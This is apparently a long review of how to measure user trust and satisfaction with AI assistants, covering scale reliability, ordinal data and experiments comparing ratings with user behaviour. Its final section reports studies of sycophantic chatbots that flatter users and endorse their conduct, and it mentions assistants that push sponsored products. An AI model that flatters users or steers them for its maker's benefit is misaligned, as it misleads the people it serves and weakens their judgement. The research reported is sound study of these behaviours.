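Asking each person two more questions therefore lets the researcher recruit 28 fewer people per group, which is usually worthwhile. But a very small study would still probably miss the difference. With 20 people per group, the extra questions raise the chance of detecting it only from about 23% to about 30%.

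The third row is probably closer to real questionnaires than the second, because items on the same page often share errors. Someone who misunderstands "reliable", for example, may well misunderstand "dependable" in the same way. Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007), in *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs*, report Drolet and Morrison's calculation that if the errors of two items correlate at 0.60, the pair is equivalent to only 1.25 independent items, and an unlimited number of such items to only 1.67.

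In the trust example, that level of shared error leaves the three-item average with a reliability of 0.67. But the items would correlate at 0.84, so the researcher would calculate an alpha of 0.94 and think the scale was excellent. Shared error raises alpha just as shared trust does. The two near-identical benevolence items that Liu and colleagues found in their trust questionnaire are an example of this overlap.

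The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that people answer the last item as carefully as the first. *Teachers' Perception of Student Coping With Emergency Remote Instruction*, a pandemic-era study that used single items, notes that attention may fall as a questionnaire gets longer. If so, the third item adds slightly less reliability than the formula predicts, and the thirtieth may add much less.

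Researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha for a single item, and repeating the item later is awkward because trust may have changed since the chat. They can instead give people both the single item and an established scale. If the two measure the same thing, the item's reliability is their squared correlation divided by the scale's reliability. For example, if a trust item correlates at 0.70 with a scale whose reliability is 0.90, the item's reliability is 0.49 / 0.90 = 0.54. *A caveat on using single-item versus multiple-item scales* applied this kind of correction to questionnaires on belief in a just world and found qualified support for single items, and only where the construct was homogeneous.

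### The case for one item

Bergkvist and Rossiter made the best-known argument for single items. They claimed that one item is enough for a "doubly concrete" construct, such as how much someone likes an advert, where everyone knows what they are rating and understands the quality in the same way.

In one study, 92 business students saw four print adverts, for painkillers, coffee, a pension plan and jeans. They rated each advert on three pairs of adjectives, such as good/bad, and then rated the brand. The three-item advert rating correlated with liking for the brand at 0.75, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.68, and the good/bad item alone correlated at 0.72, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.67. The three-item correlation was higher for all four adverts, but only by 0.01 to 0.03, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers concluded that single items should replace scales for constructs like these.

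Diamantopoulos, Sarstedt and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines for choosing between multi-item and single-item scales for construct measurement*, point out that Bergkvist and Rossiter used the wrong significance test. It was designed for correlations from separate groups of people, but the same students had supplied the data for both correlations. They repeated the study with 520 students and a suitable test. For three of the four products, each single item predicted liking for the brand significantly worse than the full five-item scale did.

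The choice of item mattered more than the number of items. The full scale correlated with brand liking at 0.81 or 0.82 for every product, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for good/bad alone and 0.38 to 0.53 for informative/uninformative alone. Good items are difficult to pick in advance. When 100 people rated a car advert, one item about enjoyment predicted their liking for the brand as well as the whole scale did (0.63). In the next study, with different people and another car brand, the same item's correlation was 0.42, against 0.65 for the scale.

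Diamantopoulos and colleagues simulated 181,758 datasets. The multi-item scale predicted significantly better in 59.9% of them and the single item in 14.1%, and the rest showed no significant difference. These percentages depend on the mix of conditions simulated, so they aren't estimates of how often a single item will do worse in practice. The researchers advise that a single item is reasonably safe when the items in the full scale correlate above 0.80 or the scale's alpha exceeds 0.90.

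Diamantopoulos and colleagues also accept single items for samples below 50, which is doubtful advice. In a small sample, a significance test rarely finds a difference between the item and the scale, even when the item is worse, and small studies especially need reliable measures.

The largest review supports using single items. Ang and Eisend (2018), in *Single versus Multiple Measurement of Attitudes*, combined 189 advertising studies with nearly 40,000 participants. They tested whether the effects of humour, credible sources and other advert features differed between studies that measured attitudes with one item and studies that used several. Only one of their 22 tests was significant, and they attributed it to chance.

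This is good evidence that single items don't have a large, consistent disadvantage, but weaker evidence that they have none. If single items have a reliability of 0.60 and scales 0.82, effects should look about 14% smaller with single items, so a correlation of 0.15 on a scale would appear as 0.13. Each comparison rested on between 12 and 28 studies, and the estimates varied by far more than that difference. Humour, for instance, correlated with liking for adverts at 0.23 in single-item studies and 0.17 in the others, but with liking for brands at 0.05 and 0.16. Ang and Eisend argue that low statistical power can't easily explain their results, because the differences went in both directions, but noisy estimates would also produce that pattern.

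Ang and Eisend give the intention to buy a particular product as an example of a doubly concrete construct. By the same reasoning, "I would use this assistant the next time I shop for an appliance" could reasonably serve as a single item, as could a question about how easy the chat was.

### Is trust in a chatbot simple enough?

The evidence on trust is mixed. McGrath and colleagues found an alpha of 0.97 for the three S-TIAS items, which comfortably meets the condition Diamantopoulos and colleagues set for using a single item. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment on AI-generated search answers, five trust items also formed a single factor.

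*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) found three correlated factors in trust. The first was about whether AI tools work well, the second about whether they seem to care, and the third about whether they explain themselves. The item "I trust the responses" would mostly measure the first. The items for the third factor are about whether people *would* trust AI more if it gave explanations or sources, so someone who currently has no trust in AI could strongly agree with all of them.

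*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, which introduces PT-LLM-8, an eight-item scale for language models, falls in between. Its items form one factor with an alpha of 0.90, but that implies an average inter-item correlation of only about 0.53. Detecting the same half-point difference as before would take about 70 people per group with all eight items and about 119 with one typical item.

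Much of this disagreement may come from differences in what people are rating. People who read one search answer probably form one judgement of it, so five questions would measure the same judgement five times. People rating AI in general have much more to disagree about. Everett and colleagues say that trust in AI is "not one thing", because it varies between systems, people and contexts. A post-task questionnaire covers one assistant after one conversation, so a single item is easier to defend there than in an opinion survey.

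Researchers have tested few single items about AI directly. *Can we assess attitudes toward AI with single items* gave two samples of German speakers (151 and 386 people) one positive and one negative item about AI, along with two established questionnaires. The single items had moderate to large correlations with the questionnaires, and all the measures were associated with trust in ChatGPT. But in the smaller sample, the best predictor of that trust was the AI acceptance scale from one of the questionnaires. These results are encouraging for quick surveys of attitudes, but they don't validate a single item for trust in an assistant that someone has just used.

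*What Does a Single-Item Measure of Job Stressfulness Assess?* notes an advantage of single items, which is that a general question lets people weigh whatever matters to them, whereas a scale restricts them to factors the researchers chose. But nobody can tell what they weighed. Ines might rate her trust in the chatbot at 3 because of its commissions or because it got one price wrong, and the company would need a different fix in each case. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of trust in automated driving, acknowledges this problem and the low precision of single items, but still considers one item effective for its purposes.

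A single seven-point item has seven possible scores, while the sum of three such items has 19. Adding response options to a single item can recover some of that precision. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* had participants rate how trustworthy their adviser was from 1 to 100. Few people can tell a 71 from a 73, so the gain in precision is much smaller than the increase in options.

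### Averaging ordered answers

Ratings are ordinal, meaning that the options have an order but no fixed distance between them. Going from "disagree" to "neutral" may take a much larger change of opinion than going from "agree" to "strongly agree". Researchers who average ratings assume that all the steps are equal. An average also hides how the answers are spread, so two chatbots can have the same average even if people's ratings of one vary much more than their ratings of the other.

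| Rating | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 70 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Most people quite like chatbot A, while chatbot B delights 70 people and badly disappoints 25, perhaps because it fails on one type of request. A company would want to know this, and a bar chart of the answers would clearly show it.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed that analysing ordinal data with methods meant for continuous measurements can produce false alarms, miss real effects, and even reverse the order of two groups. According to *Ordinal Models*, a teaching resource on the subject, they surveyed 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data and found that all of them used such methods.

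Average ratings can rank two chatbots in the opposite order from people's average feelings about them. Suppose each person has a hidden feeling about a chatbot on a continuous line and ticks the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Feelings about chatbot C average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and feelings about chatbot D average 4.6 with a standard deviation of 2. D's average rating is still lower, at 4.0 compared with 4.2 for C, because anyone who feels 7 about D can tick only 5, while people who dislike it can tick 1 or 2 and pull the average down.

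Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) recommend ordinal regression, which estimates respondents' hidden feelings and the cut-off points between response options, and provide a tutorial with free software. *Ordinal Models* argues that the usual alternative, a rank-based test, discards information.

Geoff Norman had defended averaging in 2010, arguing that t-tests and similar methods are robust enough to use on Likert data with little risk of a wrong conclusion. His question partly differs from Liddell and Kruschke's. A t-test works well for checking whether two groups' average *ratings* differ, provided the groups are reasonably large, because averages of many answers vary in a nearly normal way. But a higher average rating doesn't always mean a better opinion, as the example of C and D shows.

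The ordinal approach also assumes that the hidden feelings follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one, which nobody can observe. A company might also care more about how many customers tick 1 than about a hidden average. The two approaches will usually agree on the average of several items when the spreads are similar and few people are at either end. When most people tick 5 on a single five-point item, researchers should show the full distribution and check the result with an ordinal model.

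### How answers go astray

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study based on a national survey in China, used a short trust questionnaire that measured competence with one favourable item and one reverse-coded item about wariness. The two items barely correlated, although both were supposed to measure competence. As with TIAS, the cause could be habitual agreement or a real difference between trust and wariness.

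The habit of ticking the same score whatever happens affects both groups in an experiment, so it mostly cancels out when researchers compare them, but it still shrinks the difference between them. If one person in ten always ticks 6, a true difference of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.45, and the researcher needs about 78 people per group instead of 63 to detect it.

**Ceiling effects.** The average satisfaction of 4.5 in the Rufus study left little room for a better assistant to score higher. On the hidden line used for chatbots C and D, with a standard deviation of 1, an improvement of one point raises the average rating by 0.93 if that average starts at 3, but by only 0.38 if it starts at 4.5. More response options at the top of the scale, or harder tasks, would help.

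People who like a chatbot may rate everything about it highly. In *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System* (2025), participants rated whether the system felt human-like, whether its answers were practical and whether they would adopt it. The researchers took the alpha of 0.911 as a sign of one coherent construct. As with the hotel chatbot, the high alpha may only reflect a general feeling about the system.

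People seem to stop reading each question closely in a long list of similar ones. Drolet and Morrison tested this by adding an unrelated item, unfamiliar/familiar, to a set of questions about an advert. Bergkvist and Rossiter report that the gap between ratings of the first item and the unrelated one shrank by about 20% when the set grew from two items to five, and by about 38% when it grew to ten. A long scale can therefore hide a bad item and have a higher alpha because of it.

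Two ratings from the same person, on the same page and in the same format, tend to correlate because they share a method, even if the things they measure don't correlate. If a tenth of the variation in each rating comes from how people use rating scales, ratings of two unrelated constructs will correlate at about 0.10. Bergkvist and Rossiter looked for this inflation by comparing item formats and found none, but all their measures came from the same booklet at the same sitting, so they had no uninflated correlation to compare against.

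Bergkvist (2015), in *Appropriate use of single-item measures is here to stay*, replies to the marketing researcher Wagner Kamakura, who had raised this objection. Kamakura had also found that single items predicted real milk purchases less well than scales did. According to Ang and Eisend, Bergkvist dismissed that result because Kamakura hadn't defined the attitudes clearly and at least one might not be concrete. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because whenever a single item predicts poorly, its defenders can say the construct wasn't concrete enough.

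Participants often guess which answer the researchers want and may give it to please them. In 450 interviews in Bangalore, Nicola Dell and colleagues (2012) found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. The figure was about five times when the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator. An online questionnaire with no interviewer should reduce the effect, but asking about "our new assistant" may bring some of it back.

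Diamantopoulos and colleagues note that the answer to one question often influences the answer to the next. This matters most for single items, because no later item can compensate. A trust item that follows a question about manipulative adverts might get a lower rating than the same item at the top of the page. Bergkvist and Rossiter asked students about the brand as a whole before its specific qualities, so that they wouldn't base their overall opinion on the details they had just rated. Shuffling the order for each person spreads the effect evenly across items, though it adds some noise to each.

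### Thirteen items and thirteen tests

Suppose researchers use the 13 agreement statements from the Rufus survey to compare two equally good assistants. If the items were independent and the researchers tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. They could then wrongly report, for example, that one assistant was significantly more enjoyable.

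Questionnaire items are usually correlated, and the more they correlate, the lower the chance of at least one false positive. The expected number of false positives stays at 13 × 0.05 = 0.65, so fewer studies have any, but those that do tend to have several. Enjoyment, ease and helpfulness might all turn out significant together, and readers may take this for three pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

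This is a problem for studies that collect several items per construct and then test each separately. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, a 2026 study, had participants rate a human technician, an AI assistant and the two as a team on three trust items each. The researchers analysed every item individually to keep distinct qualities apart, although the alphas were between 0.945 and 0.963. Alphas that high mean the items correlate at 0.85 or more on average, so testing them separately adds little to testing their average.

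The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 13 tests, each p-value must be below 0.38%. To detect a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations at that threshold, a researcher using single items with a reliability of 0.60 needs about 186 people per group. A researcher who names trust as the main outcome in advance can test it at the 5% threshold, and needs 77 people per group if three parallel items measure it. The researcher can still report the other ratings as exploratory results.

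## Experiments that compare ratings with what users do

Better questions and more participants make ratings more precise, but researchers have to record behaviour in the same experiment to find out whether people act on their answers. Chengbo Zheng and colleagues did this in *Is That Clear?*, where people made everyday decisions, including what to buy, with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Several of the questionnaire items are close to those in the Rufus survey.

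### Clarifying questions and faulty answers

Zheng and colleagues studied what happens when an assistant asks about people's preferences before it answers. Each of their 180 participants made three decisions from a set of six, such as choosing earbuds for cycling, buying a smart lock or renting a flat in Chicago. For each decision, an on-screen brief listed three requirements. The lock needed a keypad, installation within a week, and a way to let a neighbour in every day for eleven days to feed the cat.

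Half of the participants sent a prepared request and got an answer of about 200 words. The other half first answered two questions, such as whether they would rather fit a lock themselves or pay someone, and the answer followed their choices. The researchers prepared every paragraph in advance, so they controlled the mistakes. Each person got one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement. In one faulty answer, the assistant recommended fitting the lock yourself, as the person had asked, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

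The researchers planted only mistakes that broke a stated requirement, because people rarely caught the other kind they had considered, factual errors that contradicted the linked source. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. The Rufus item on product information depends on people spotting such factual errors.

After reading each answer, participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request. They then rated their confidence in using the answer as it stood, its usefulness, and how mentally demanding it was to evaluate. At the end they rated the assistant as a whole, including satisfaction (one item) and trust (the three S-TIAS items). The researchers revealed the mistakes only after these ratings.

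| Measure | No questions first | Clarifying questions first | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Confidence in using the answer (0–100) | 61 | 68 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
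| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Usefulness of the answer (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Mental demand of evaluating it (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 | No |

The clarifying questions made people more likely to accept both correct answers (by 15 points) and faulty ones (by 13 points), but not noticeably worse at telling the two apart. At these rates, if 90 of every 100 answers were correct, people who had answered the questions would accept 68 correct answers instead of 55, and 5 faulty ones instead of 4. Accepting more correct answers might be worth the additional faulty one when people are choosing earbuds, but not when they are choosing medicines.

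Some of the extra acceptance was also reasonable, because people who had answered questions got options that suited them, while the others got random options. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers whose mistake was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% of those whose mistake was elsewhere. Many seem to have considered the installation settled once they had said they would fit the lock themselves and the answer reflected that. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange itself made people feel understood, or that a paragraph matching their own choice looked right at a glance, but they acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

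### Which ratings moved with behaviour

Ratings of the need to double-check matched behaviour best. People who had answered questions felt less need to check and spent about a third less time reviewing. The match isn't perfect, because they didn't open the linked sources significantly less often (37% of answers against 46%).

Satisfaction also rose, as did the acceptance of faulty answers. A company that compared the two versions on satisfaction alone would choose the one with clarifying questions without learning that users accepted more faulty answers with it.

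None of the three trust items differed significantly between the groups. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people thought the task was better specified without thinking better of the assistant. That is plausible, but the statistics don't clearly separate trust from satisfaction. With 90 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.42 standard deviations. Satisfaction differed by about 0.3 standard deviations and only just reached significance (p = .043). The trust items all had p-values of .14 or higher, which allows for differences of up to about 0.22 standard deviations, so trust may have differed nearly as much as satisfaction did. After a Bonferroni correction for all ten of the ratings given at the end, none would be significant. The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger, especially for review time (p = .003).

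When asked directly, 81% of participants agreed that the assistant's clarifying questions made them trust the final response more, though they may have meant that particular answer and not the assistant. Nobody saw the same answer with and without the questions, so participants were guessing at the cause. The comparison between groups is better evidence of the questions' effect.

A violation lowered an answer's usefulness rating by only 0.35 points out of 7, partly because many people missed it. When the researchers explained each mistake afterwards, participants said they had noticed it in 45% of cases. If everyone else rated the faulty answers as highly as correct ones, those who noticed marked them down by about 0.8 points. That is still a small penalty for breaking a stated requirement, though the answer's other two paragraphs were fine.

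Ratings of mental demand barely changed, although people spent much less time on each answer. The two measures needn't change together, since someone who reads for 55 seconds may find each second as demanding as someone who reads for 81 does. The ratings were also about the same for correct and faulty answers, so they didn't indicate which answers were faulty.

Suspicion hardly affected behaviour either. In 23% of cases, people said afterwards that they had suspected a problem without identifying it. They had kept the faulty paragraph in 90% of those cases, compared with 92% when they had noticed nothing and 24% when they had noticed the specific mistake. Some of that suspicion was probably hindsight, because the researchers had just explained the mistake. Still, the result suggests that a distrust item could pick up real unease that never leads to a correction. Self-reported habits were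 also a poor guide to behaviour. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

### PaperTrail: lower trust, the same amount of editing

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, found nearly the opposite, with a clear change in rated trust but no significant change in behaviour. PaperTrail is an interface that splits an AI answer into claims, matches each one to evidence in the source papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and an ordinary interface with source citations for the other. They could put questions to a chatbot in both.

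The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the draft:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version)

The count leaves out common words such as "the". If a draft has 150 other words and someone replaces 30 of them, reliance is 1 − 30/150 = 0.80. Someone who changes nothing scores 1.

Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with the ordinary interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = .015), but reliance did not differ significantly (0.73 and 0.75). Trust and reliance correlated at 0.57 with the ordinary interface but only 0.06 with PaperTrail, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that PaperTrail may have broken the link between the two. With only 26 people, though, the plausible range is roughly 0.2 to 0.8 for the first correlation and −0.3 to 0.4 for the second, so the evidence for a broken link is weak.

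The reliance score also measures whether people edited the draft, not whether they checked it. Someone who verified every claim and found the draft sound would score 1, the same as someone who never read it. One participant described something close to the first case, making no edits but asking questions to verify the accuracy of the responses. Someone who trusted every fact but rewrote the draft because they disliked the prose would score low.

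More than half of the participants gave a simpler explanation for the unchanged editing, which was a lack of time, since the guidance was to spend about 20 minutes on each draft and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Martin-Boyle and colleagues add that learning a new interface may have taken effort that would otherwise have gone into editing. They also suggest that PaperTrail may have made some people more trusting and others less, which the averages would hide. A direct test would be to check whether the people whose trust fell most also edited most.

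Some of the drop in trust may reflect irritation with the interface rather than healthy caution about the language model. PaperTrail's usability rating was also lower (4.48 against 5.05), and trust correlated with usability at more than 0.7 for both interfaces. The trust items were about the language model, but participants struggling with a cluttered screen may not have separated their opinion of the model from their opinion of the interface.

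### Warm chatbots and unopened links

Tone can also change behaviour. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half of the participants got a neutral chatbot, and half got a warm one that used emojis and mildly flattered them by opening with "Amazing question!" Participants could look things up anywhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

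The warm chatbot roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, but it had no significant effect on how often they checked. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance. Warmth therefore seems likely to make people agree more with whatever a chatbot suggests. The evidence is modest, because the effect wasn't significant when Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together.

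Unlike the other two studies, this one found that rated trust matched behaviour. The researchers measured trust in chatbots for finding information with four items adapted from the Trust in Automation Scale and its short form. People with higher scores agreed with the chatbot more often and were less likely to consult other sources. Trust made their answers more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out overall, so high trust evidently did not indicate that people knew when to trust the chatbot.

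The items probably matched what participants did because they were about chatbots in general, and a general rating suits a general habit better than a single decision. Checking was a general habit in this experiment, as 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

People gave the trust ratings after the task, although Yazan and colleagues treat them as an attitude people already held. Someone who had just looked up six answers and found three of them wrong had good reason to give a lower rating. The ratings may therefore be as much a result of the behaviour as a measure of what led to it.

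The strongest predictor of agreement was how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot. It was a stronger predictor than whether the chatbot was right, which shows that people acted on their impressions and that these were often mistaken. However, they rated the difficulty after choosing an answer, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Consulting another AI tool made people more accurate, but opening more web pages did not. The number of pages opened is therefore a doubtful measure of how well people check answers, even when a browser extension records it.

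Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, also varied a chatbot's tone. They had 57 people read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health in either a friendly or a scientific style. One of the chatbot's three replies contained a factual error, and each reply linked to two sources with the correct information. Two thirds of the participants opened none of the sources. Trust, satisfaction, accuracy and agreement with the chatbot didn't differ significantly between the two styles, but Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot.

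That result is fragile. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, and the statistical model assumes much less variation than the data had, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The model also estimated 18 parameters from 57 people, most of whom had clicked nothing. Its estimate for the effect of the persona was −71 on a logarithmic scale, which is too large to be meaningful. The finding that most people never opened a source is much more reliable.

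Trust and agreement were uncorrelated in this study, but the researchers calculated agreement from three true-or-false questions, so it could take only four values. It could also misclassify people who relied on the chatbot. One participant accepted the chatbot's mistaken claim that heart risk rises above 600 milligrams of caffeine, reasoned that 500 was close to that, and answered correctly, which would count as disagreeing with the chatbot. Another participant was satisfied because the chatbot gave links but admitted not having checked them, so links can evidently raise a rating without changing what people do.

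### Feeling faster and being faster

Perceived helpfulness is easier to test than trust, because "it saved me time" is a factual claim. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they regularly worked on, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use.

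Before the tasks, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% on average. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The programmers were experts, and each had done about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, but their estimates were still wrong about the direction of the effect. Nobody does the same task both ways, so a programmer has to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise, just as a Rufus shopper has to imagine shopping without Rufus. The estimate had hardly changed from the forecast, which suggests that many were still reporting what they had expected. Work that feels easier may also seem quicker.

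The trial is still useful as evidence about self-report, but its result on speed is out of date. In a later experiment, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). The true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

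METR then piloted an experiment in which everyone gets the same task. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6, an older model, achieved in eight. That speed-up of 1.8 times is relative to the older model, not to working without AI.

The later figures don't make the programmers' estimates from early 2025 any more accurate, because those estimates were about the tools they had at the time. METR still considers self-reported speed-ups potentially quite unreliable, though it hopes that combining careful questions with records of how people spend their time could produce something useful. Measured time also has problems, because programmers recorded how long each task took, and some found this difficult when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

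Self-reports may be better for ranking tasks by how much AI helps than for measuring the gains. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's later data to estimate a speed-up of 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that difference is real, the programmers had some idea of where AI would help them most, even if they misjudged how much.

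Their belief that AI helped also affected what they did. Some turned down paid work rather than do half of it without AI, although METR thinks a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed. A helpfulness rating can therefore be a good predictor of whether people keep using a tool, even when it is a poor measure of time saved.

### Which measures should agree

Defenders of trust questionnaires can reply, following Lee and See, that trust is an attitude and needn't match any one behaviour. This is a good reply for PaperTrail, where participants were short of time. An older experiment, cited in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023), also supports it. People in that experiment rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but followed its requests anyway.

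Researchers need to decide before an experiment which measures should agree. Otherwise they can excuse every mismatch between ratings and behaviour, and no behaviour could ever count against a trust questionnaire. Agreement is most likely when the rating and the behaviour concern the same thing at the same time, and when people are free to act on their opinion.

| Rating | Behaviour or outcome | Should they agree? |
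|---|---|---|
| Estimated time saved | Measured time saved | Yes. They are the same quantity, so a gap is an error |
| Confidence in using this answer | Accepting this answer | Yes. They concern the same answer at the same moment |
| Need to double-check | Review time and sources opened | Yes, if people have the time and means to check |
| General trust in chatbots | Checking habits over many questions | Yes, on average, but not for any one answer |
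| Trust in this assistant | Accepting one of its answers | Loosely, because that answer may look better or worse than usual |
| Usefulness of an answer | Whether the answer is correct | Only if people can spot the errors |
| Mental demand | Time spent | Not necessarily, because a short task can be hard |

The gap that METR found is more serious than the one in PaperTrail. Someone can distrust a model and still leave its draft unedited when only five minutes remain, but a programmer who believes that AI cut their working time by 20% when it added 19% is mistaken.

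Measures that should agree will still correlate weakly if either is noisy, and a single decision to accept an answer is as crude a measure as a single questionnaire item. The correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a trust scale has a reliability of 0.90 and one accept-or-reject decision has a reliability of 0.30, the limit is √(0.90 × 0.30) = 0.52. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of six such decisions has a reliability of 0.72, which raises the limit to 0.80. Researchers who compare trust with behaviour should therefore observe several decisions per person.

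How well a trust rating predicts use also depends on when it is taken. In interviews with 12 users of voice assistants, Baughan and colleagues found that people often stopped using the assistant for a task it had failed at, then resumed after a short break. A rating taken right after the failure might predict the break, but it would poorly predict what the person did later.

Even when a rating and a behaviour agree, neither may reflect the quality of the answers. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered questions felt less need to check and spent less time checking, although the answers they received broke as many requirements as everyone else's. This was visible only because the answers contained planted mistakes. Someone testing a shopping assistant could do the same by having it recommend a chair that is over budget, then recording how many shoppers put it in the basket and how they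 rate the advice.

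## Experiments with flattering and sponsored assistants

The mistakes planted in *Is That Clear?* benefited nobody, but an assistant can also mislead people in ways that benefit its maker, by agreeing with users who are wrong or by recommending whatever an advertiser has paid to promote. Researchers have built assistants that do these things and given their users the usual questionnaires. In most of these experiments, people rated the assistant no lower than a more honest version, and in some they rated it higher.

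### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint covers only two of the experiments but describes the questionnaire in more detail.

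In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people each had an eight-round conversation with a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. Half of them got a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and half got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable.

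The table shows how ratings after flattering replies differed from ratings after critical ones in the first imagined-dispute experiment and in the live chats. The trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Measure | What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The quality of the AI model's response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | Dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous | +0.47 | +0.43 |
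| Moral trust | Moral, truthful, considerate, genuine, has integrity, has goodwill | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Reuse intention | Likelihood of using the model "for similar questions in the future" | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Being in the right | Whether their own behaviour was right or wrong | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | Whether they should apologise, make things better and change something about themselves | −1.34 | −0.49 |

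All of these differences were significant. Judging from the confidence intervals, flattery in the live chats raised ratings of the chatbot by about 0.3 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by about 0.6. In the imagined disputes, people also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three quarters of the others.

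The harm is clearest in the imagined disputes, where the forum's verdict provides a standard for judging who was at fault. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about quarrels in which either side might reasonably be right, so some participants probably owed no apology. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the gap in ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of the critical chatbot telling them their behaviour was unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

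Participants also wrote down their impressions. About 7% of those who got flattering replies described the AI as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% of those who got critical replies.

### Fairer comparisons

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by using a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies. They had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either the neutral chatbot or a flattering one. People rated the flattering one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (by 0.73), but not for practical advice. These ratings seem quite accurate, since people noticed that the flattering chatbot was kinder without thinking it was better informed.

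In a separate test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But the critical chatbot in their experiments may have caused some of the difference they found by pushing people towards an apology.

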